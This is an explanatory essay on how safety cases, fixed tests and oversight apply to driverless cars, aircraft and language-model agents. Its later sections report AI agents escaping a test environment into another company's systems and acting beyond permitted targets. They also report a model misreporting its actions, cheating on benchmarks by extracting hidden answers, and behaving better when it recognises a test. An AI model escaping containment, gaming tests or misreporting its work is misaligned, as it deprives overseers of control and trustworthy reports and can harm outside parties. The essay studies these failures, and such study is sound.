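Safety cases are older than driverless cars. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The operator, who knows the installation best, has to explain why it is safe, and the regulator examines the explanation.

Suppose a company claims that its driverless cars are safe around school buses in a particular city. It would divide that claim into smaller ones and look for reasons to doubt each:

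| Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises a stopped school bus | No misses in 3,000 randomly chosen encounters | A neighbouring district's buses have different flashing lights |
| The car waits until the lights stop flashing | 500 correct simulated stops | The company has since updated the software |
| Remote assistants don't send the car past the bus | Records of their training | An assistant has already given a wrong answer about a bus |

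The company can answer a doubt with more evidence, a change to the car or a limit on its use. For example, it could keep its cars out of regular use in the neighbouring district until they had handled enough buses there. The assessor also has to check whether the smaller claims are enough to support the main one, because all three could be true and the car could still pass a bus hidden behind a lorry.

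If a case depends on 20 independent claims and the assessor is 95% sure of each, the chance that all of them are true is only about 36%. Real claims are rarely independent, and a good case supports its important claims in more than one way, but a case that relies on many convincing claims is still weaker than it looks.

UL 4600 applies this method to autonomous products, including driverless cars. UL, an American standards organisation, first published it in 2020. It lists many hazards and common mistakes for developers to consider, but sets no pass mark or required number of test miles. An independent assessor checks the case. The National Academies describe the resulting documents as detailed and evolving, with evidence and reasoning supporting every claim. Developers also choose measurements, such as how often a car comes too close to a pedestrian, to detect whether a claim stops being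 true once the cars are in use.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a preliminary document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It extends the search for causes of harm to the data, so a team has to treat a shortage of training images of people in reflective clothing as a possible cause of an accident, much as a brake engineer treats a leaking hose. The team then uses evidence to argue that the errors left in the trained component are acceptable.

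### The UN regulation of June 2026

The United Nations' World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the draft took about ten years to finish and uses a safety case instead of a single performance threshold. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. UN Regulation 157, by contrast, uses the performance of a driver model to determine which collisions count as failures.

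Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* outlines the draft's main duties for manufacturers. A manufacturer must have a safety management system, the procedures and responsibilities for keeping its cars safe from development through use, and must submit that system to an audit. Its safety case must show that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk. Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them and report serious events to the authorities.

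The manufacturer must also show that its test methods are credible, including any virtual testing tools (UN News, 2026). A company that relied on simulated pedestrians would have to justify trusting them, and an assessor would have to decide how closely they must match real ones.

The forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements that have different legal effects. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) explains that under the 1958 agreement, manufacturers can sell a car produced in one member country in the others without further checks. A weak assessment in one country could therefore allow unsafe cars to be sold in many others. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition and obliges a country that votes for a regulation only to consider adopting it.

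Officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027. A May 2026 status report on GlobalAutoRegs lists the safety-case requirements and mutual recognition among the subjects for later work. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed in October that manufacturers also have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Such a plan would matter if many cars made the same mistake, as Waymo's did at lane closures in May.

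### American and Chinese plans

NHTSA would find it hard to base a binding standard on a safety case, because American law requires its standards to be "stated in objective terms". In July 2026 its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, announced plans for standards based on "behavioral competencies", the things a driverless car should be able to do, with tests to measure them. Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* reports that he wanted a manufacturer to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". Officials hope to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

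On 30 July NHTSA announced a $5 million research consortium with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an affiliate of the engineering society SAE, to gather data for these standards. The project, called ASCEND, will last three years, according to the law firm Hunton, so it may still be running when the standards are due. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and will take comments until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It has scheduled a workshop on driverless-car research and rules for 1 and 2 December 2026. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) gives the programme.

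Another proposal, from NHTSA, would let driverless cars omit the brake pedal but keep the existing performance requirements, Stillman reports. Physical performance is much easier to test than decisions, because an engineer can measure stopping distance whether a foot or a computer applies the brakes. No existing requirement covers how a car should respond to an officer's hand signals, and someone will have to devise a way to measure that too.

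NHTSA has also tried an approach between a fixed test and a safety case. In July it exempted Zoox, which builds robotaxis without a steering wheel, from parts of eight safety standards. According to Hunton, NHTSA can issue operating authorisations that change as Zoox's driving system develops. This lets the agency require more evidence before it permits wider use, instead of deciding once for all later versions.

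China is preparing a mandatory national safety standard for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 cars, which need no driver within their operational design domain (ODD). The standard was in the approval process in July 2026 (Huang, 2026, *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard*).

### Aviation asks how the function learned

EASA uses what it calls learning assurance to make up for the loss of readable code. Its guidance, expanded in March 2024, covers systems that assist pilots or work alongside them. Developers first define the conditions in which the component will work and the data it needs, then show that their data are complete and representative enough. They keep separate data for the final test and check that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output. After installing the network on the aircraft's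 computer, they test it again because rounding there can alter its outputs.

EASA also asks for an estimate of how well the component will do on data it has not seen. If a network gets 100 of 10,000 independent test images wrong, its developers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 1.2%. The estimate holds only for images from the same conditions as the test images. An error rate of 1.2% is also far from one failure in a billion flight hours, so aircraft designers would need other protection around such a network.

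The 2024 guidance is not binding. EASA published its first formal regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025. SAE and EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, have been preparing a joint process standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. The standard, still a draft in 2025, concentrates on components that finish learning before they enter service. For these components, it is meant to fill part of the role that DO-178C has for hand-written software, by setting out what developers must record and check at each stage.

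### What developers can't yet provide

Better procedures won't help much if developers can't produce the evidence. The National Academies concluded in 2025 that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards. One reason is that training usually reduces the average error, which can increase errors in rare cases. Suppose a detector misses 1% of ordinary pedestrians, who appear in 99% of its images, and 10% of unusual ones, who appear in the rest. If further training changes those miss rates to 0.9% and 15%, the overall rate falls from 1.09% to 1.04%, even though the detector misses 50% more unusual pedestrians.

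The National Academies recommend setting an accuracy target for each scenario, with stricter targets where an error would do more harm, and collecting training data until the learned component meets them. A separate team should write its own data requirements and gather its own test data. If both teams overlook the same kind of pedestrian, neither will find a fault in how the component handles it.

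Safety engineers also assume that a system stays within its operational design domain (ODD). A car designed for clear weather has to notice fog before it can stop driving, and it may need another learned function to detect it. The National Academies want learned components to raise an alarm when they meet something unfamiliar, but a network may not have learned to represent the features that make an object unfamiliar. Engineers can test the alarm only with unfamiliar objects they have thought of, so nobody can establish before deployment that those objects are representative of the ones the car will meet.

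Traditional safety engineering tries to remove uncertainty, but a car with imperfect sensors has to take uncertainty into account when it acts. If the car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down and collect more sensor data. To do that, its network must output a calibrated confidence figure, so that answers given with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. A raw score such as SMIRK's cut-off of 0.448 doesn't mean a 44.8% chance of a pedestrian unless someone has checked it against results.

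### The case against each approach

A fixed test treats every manufacturer alike, and an outsider can repeat it without trusting the company. But manufacturers can design for it, even when the test is purely physical. In 2016 IIHS took seven small SUVs with good ratings in a driver-side crash test and ran the same test on the passenger side. Only one did well enough for a good rating. The manufacturers had met the original test honestly, but several had strengthened the side that IIHS measured.

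In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that could recognise an official emissions test and reduce pollution while it lasted. A learned driving function could come to depend on a test's features without anyone intending to cheat, if its developers trained it heavily on the standard dummy. Regulators can reduce this risk by testing across a range of conditions. In one FMVSS 127 test, both cars travel at 80 km/h and NHTSA may choose any gap between them from 12 to 40 metres, but the dummy's appearance varies much less across tests.

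Fixed tests are also slow to change. Congress ordered the emergency braking standard in 2021, and under the current proposal most manufacturers would have until 2031 to comply. A developer can add a new hazard to a safety case as soon as someone notices it. The safety case can also address features of the developer's own car that no general test would cover.

The developer writes the safety case and has an incentive to make it persuasive. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, about a year after contractors had completed a safety case for the type. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a formality.

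An independent assessor doesn't necessarily prevent this, since the Nimrod project had an independent adviser. The assessor's skill matters even more for driverless cars, because the evidence may include a learned simulator, millions of images and a network that nobody can read. Monitoring after sale also depends on honest reporting. Cruise admitted in 2024 that it had given federal investigators a false report about the San Francisco crash that omitted the fact that its car had dragged the woman.

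For a known and clearly defined duty, such as stopping for a school bus, an objective test seems better than a safety case, because the company's explanation adds little. A safety case is more useful for hazards that vary between designs or that no regulator has listed. An assessor can also combine the two by picking test scenarios that the developer hasn't seen. A car that failed in 10% of such scenarios would have about a 4% chance of passing 30 of them. If it failed in one out of 1,000, it would have a 97% chance, so the assessor would have to rely on the rest of the safety case.

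## Does the contrast hold for language-model agents?

A language-model agent combines a model trained mainly on text with a program that lets the model use tools, for example to edit files, run code or browse the web. No physical law constrains what the agent does with these tools, so it falls on the decision-based side of the contrast. An assessor can limit unseen tests of a driverless car to driving, but has no such limit for an agent. Testers still generate cases, execute them and judge the results, but each step is harder than it is for a car.

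### Test sets without a domain

SMIRK's designers could describe its ODD in a sentence. Nobody has written an equivalent description for a general-purpose agent, so a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) is a sample from an undefined population. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard measure of programming ability, has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model that solves 80% of them will probably do about as well on similar problems from the same projects. The score gives no statistical grounds for predicting how well the model would work on the code of a bank's payment system written in another language.

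Tests also tend to be shorter than real work. If an agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking an unwanted action at each step, it would take at least one in about 2% of 20-step tests but in 86% of 2,000-step jobs. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes failures of this sort in a model built for long tasks, which OpenAI had let some of its staff use. The tests before deployment had not captured these failures. OpenAI paused access and turned them into new tests. It reports that doing better on those tests led to safer behaviour in use.

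OpenAI did the same after July 2026, when its agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. When it announced GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none.

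The improvement did not last into the next version. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the AI blogger thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users about what it had done and more likely to proceed without permission. OpenAI cancelled the release. Further training can undo a repair in an agent, as it can in a pedestrian detector, although here OpenAI's tests found the regression before any customer did.

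### Forecasting a rare answer

A test set may have a thousand queries, while a popular model answers billions a day. If none of the thousand produces a harmful answer, the rule of three still allows a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or three million harmful answers per billion queries.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to get more information from each query. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Their method relies on the randomness in a language model's answers. SMIRK's network always gives the same answer to the same image, but a language model usually picks each word at random, using probabilities it has calculated, so it might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and answer it once. In Pai's formula for failure probability, w(x) was either 0 or 1. For a language model, it can be any number in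 between, and Jones and colleagues call it the query's elicitation probability.

They measure this probability, p, for every query in a test set and convert it into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them:

ln(share of queries that score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst query in a much larger set. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory explains why the top end of many distributions should follow such a line. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 10,000. The logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a third, and on the line it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries:

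| Number of queries | Chance of a harmful answer from the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence, because a model can calculate that without generating thousands of answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

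Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, which implies that some of the other forecasts were wrong by a factor of thousands. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a model look safer than it is.

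A model can be risky overall even if each query carries little risk. If each of 500,000 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 39%. Jones and colleagues can also forecast this combined risk.

Jones and colleagues also tried the method on actions. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those for a medical or sales assistant, and asked a model multiple-choice questions in which one option would, for example, give it more power. Where no instructions in the test set had made the model favour that option, the forecast of the option's highest probability was wrong by 0.14 on average. Answering multiple-choice questions differs from acting through tools for several hours, as they partly acknowledge.

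The method resembles an oven test for electronics, because both extend a measured trend well beyond the measurements. Engineers can open a failed part to check that the expected chemistry caused the failure, but there is no equivalent check for the method's extrapolated trend. The largest deployment Jones and colleagues simulated had 500,000 queries, far fewer than a popular model answers in a day. They also assumed that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source.

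### One model, 62.7% or 99.9%

To execute a test, engineers have to connect the model to a harness, the program that passes it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, shows how much the harness can matter. ARC Prize runs a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. It tested Astra with two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts:

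| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features OpenAI designed. With it, Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort than with maximum effort in the standard harness.

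The standard scores are not monotone either. They fall by half between no effort and low effort and then rise, so testing only the two ends of the scale would have missed the worst result. A brake engineer can usually explain a dip in the middle of a range by a physical cause such as resonance, but nobody has a comparable theory for this dip.

Comparisons between models are misleading when the harness also differs. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely repeated comparison put Astra's 99.9% next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. In that harness, Astra scored eight times as much as Sol, while the repeated comparison implied thirteen times. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July that Sol's score depended heavily on the harness.

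ARC Prize treats the two scores as measures of different things and plans to publish both. The standard harness is better for comparing models. Anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent needs results from the harness that customers will use, but a company that builds a product on the model may write its own harness. Regulators avoid this problem with cars by testing the complete vehicle.

An agent test can also do harm outside the laboratory. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test at the time, whereas a failed brake test damages a car on a closed track.

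### What counts as solving the task?

Judging a model's work can be difficult even in programming, where a tester can run the finished code. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found this when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time.

Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR scores such runs:

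| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The upper limit in the second row is more than five years of full-time work because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which affect the estimate most. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but this doesn't measure what the model could have done honestly.

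METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says this changed none of its conclusions.

Even when a model doesn't cheat, the tests that judge its code may be wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a description of a fault and has to change the program to pass tests the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because an earlier model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

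In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. One required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution with a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. If all 82 flawed problems were impossible to solve from their descriptions, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6% on the benchmark, where the best published score was 80.9%.

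A model can pass a flawed test if the answer was in its training data. The problems are public, and OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, and placed it in roughly the right software release.

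OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others let incomplete repairs pass. The best model had scored 80.3%, so even if it solved every sound task, it must also have passed about a third of the broken ones.

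These are failures of the oracle, in a field where the oracle is supposed to be good. The SWE-bench Verified audit looked at problems that a model had often failed, so it was better at finding tests that reject correct solutions and would tend to miss tests that accept wrong ones.

### A product that can recognise its test

Engineers who test a brake assume that it will work in service as it did on the track. The same assumption failed in emissions tests of Volkswagen's diesel cars because engineers had written software to recognise the test. A language model may also behave differently when tested, without anyone having intended it. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and misbehave less when they do.

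Test results can be much weaker evidence of safety when a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary situations, and engineers test it 100 times. If it behaves the same way in tests, it has only a 0.6% chance of a clean record, so a clean record would be strong evidence that the model is safe. But if it recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in those, its chance of a clean record rises to 61%. A clean record would then be weak evidence, and more tests of the same kind would not help much.

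METR observed that Sol often reasoned about the test environment. It found the model's cheating partly reassuring, because the behaviour was fairly open and OpenAI had detected and reported it. A later model with far fewer visible faults might be better, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks testers can't tell which is true from an ordinary evaluation before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

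Unlike SMIRK's network, many language models write out their reasoning before they act, so a tester can look for right answers reached for bad reasons, as Tate recommends. This evidence is useful only while the written reasoning reflects what the model then does. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's practice of not training models on how their reasoning looks, because such training could teach them to hide it.

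### Where the comparison with cars fails

Nearly all the statistics for driving assume that the situations a car meets aren't chosen to exploit its weaknesses. In Pai's formula, the probability of an input doesn't depend on whether the function gets it wrong. But people who want dangerous information from a language model search for inputs that make it fail, then share them. A query that would turn up once in a million by chance can become common within a day. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues cover only users who don't adapt their queries in this way.

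Agents also lack the physical layer that makes some driving rules measurable. An engineer can calculate a safe following distance from speeds and braking rates, but can't calculate a similar margin for an agent that might delete the wrong database. A guardian for an agent has to limit permissions instead, for example by cutting off its access to the internet. Such limits can be strict and easy to verify, but they also remove much of what makes an agent useful, just as a cautious braking limit would keep interrupting a car on a motorway.

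In other ways, agents are easier to test and guard than cars. A harness can stop an agent before a risky action and wait for a person's approval, but a car travelling at 100 km/h can't pause for approval. Testers can also run thousands of copies of an agent at once and keep a complete record of what each did.

A language-model agent trained to finish difficult tasks may find a gap in its guardian simply because the gap leads to a higher score. The system that keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground doesn't face this problem, because the ground doesn't change in response to it. Engineers who assess an agent's guardian therefore have to assume, as security specialists do, that an opponent will try every weakness. A failure rate measured with one model also may not hold for a more capable one.

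### A safety case for training

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) still called the debate about safety cases for these models "nascent".

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. SMIRK's training could not have hurt anyone, because the network only labelled images. An agent acts through tools while it learns, so the training itself needs a safety argument. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three groups of safeguards:

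| Safeguard | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Alignment training | Check tasks for loopholes, penalise attempts to exploit them, and block progress if the model recognises too many tests |
| Containment | Strengthen the isolated environments in which models train, and have partly trained models try to escape |
| Monitoring | Keep records that nobody can alter, alert a person to dangerous actions and pause the run automatically |

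The guidelines also call for approval by senior leaders, a record of dissenting views and an account of the remaining risks. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

The blogger thezvi welcomed the list but doubted that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted attempted misconduct to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. His doubt seems justified. A list of precautions can show that a developer has been careful, but in a safety case the developer also has to argue that the precautions are enough, and nobody has measured how often most of them fail.

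Layers of protection that fail together also provide less protection than the same number of independent layers, as with a car and its guardian. A model that could recognise a test might behave well during both its alignment tests and its escape tests, which would weaken the evidence for both layers.

The September guidelines did not cover the use of models after training. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and from there to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and no longer relies on isolation alone to contain them.

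On 30 November, OpenAI proposed common limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested setting common thresholds using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and other evaluations. Perplexity is a single number that an outsider with access to the model could check, like the torque of an ignition switch. Torque determines whether the key stays in place, but nobody has shown that perplexity determines whether people can still monitor what an agent does.
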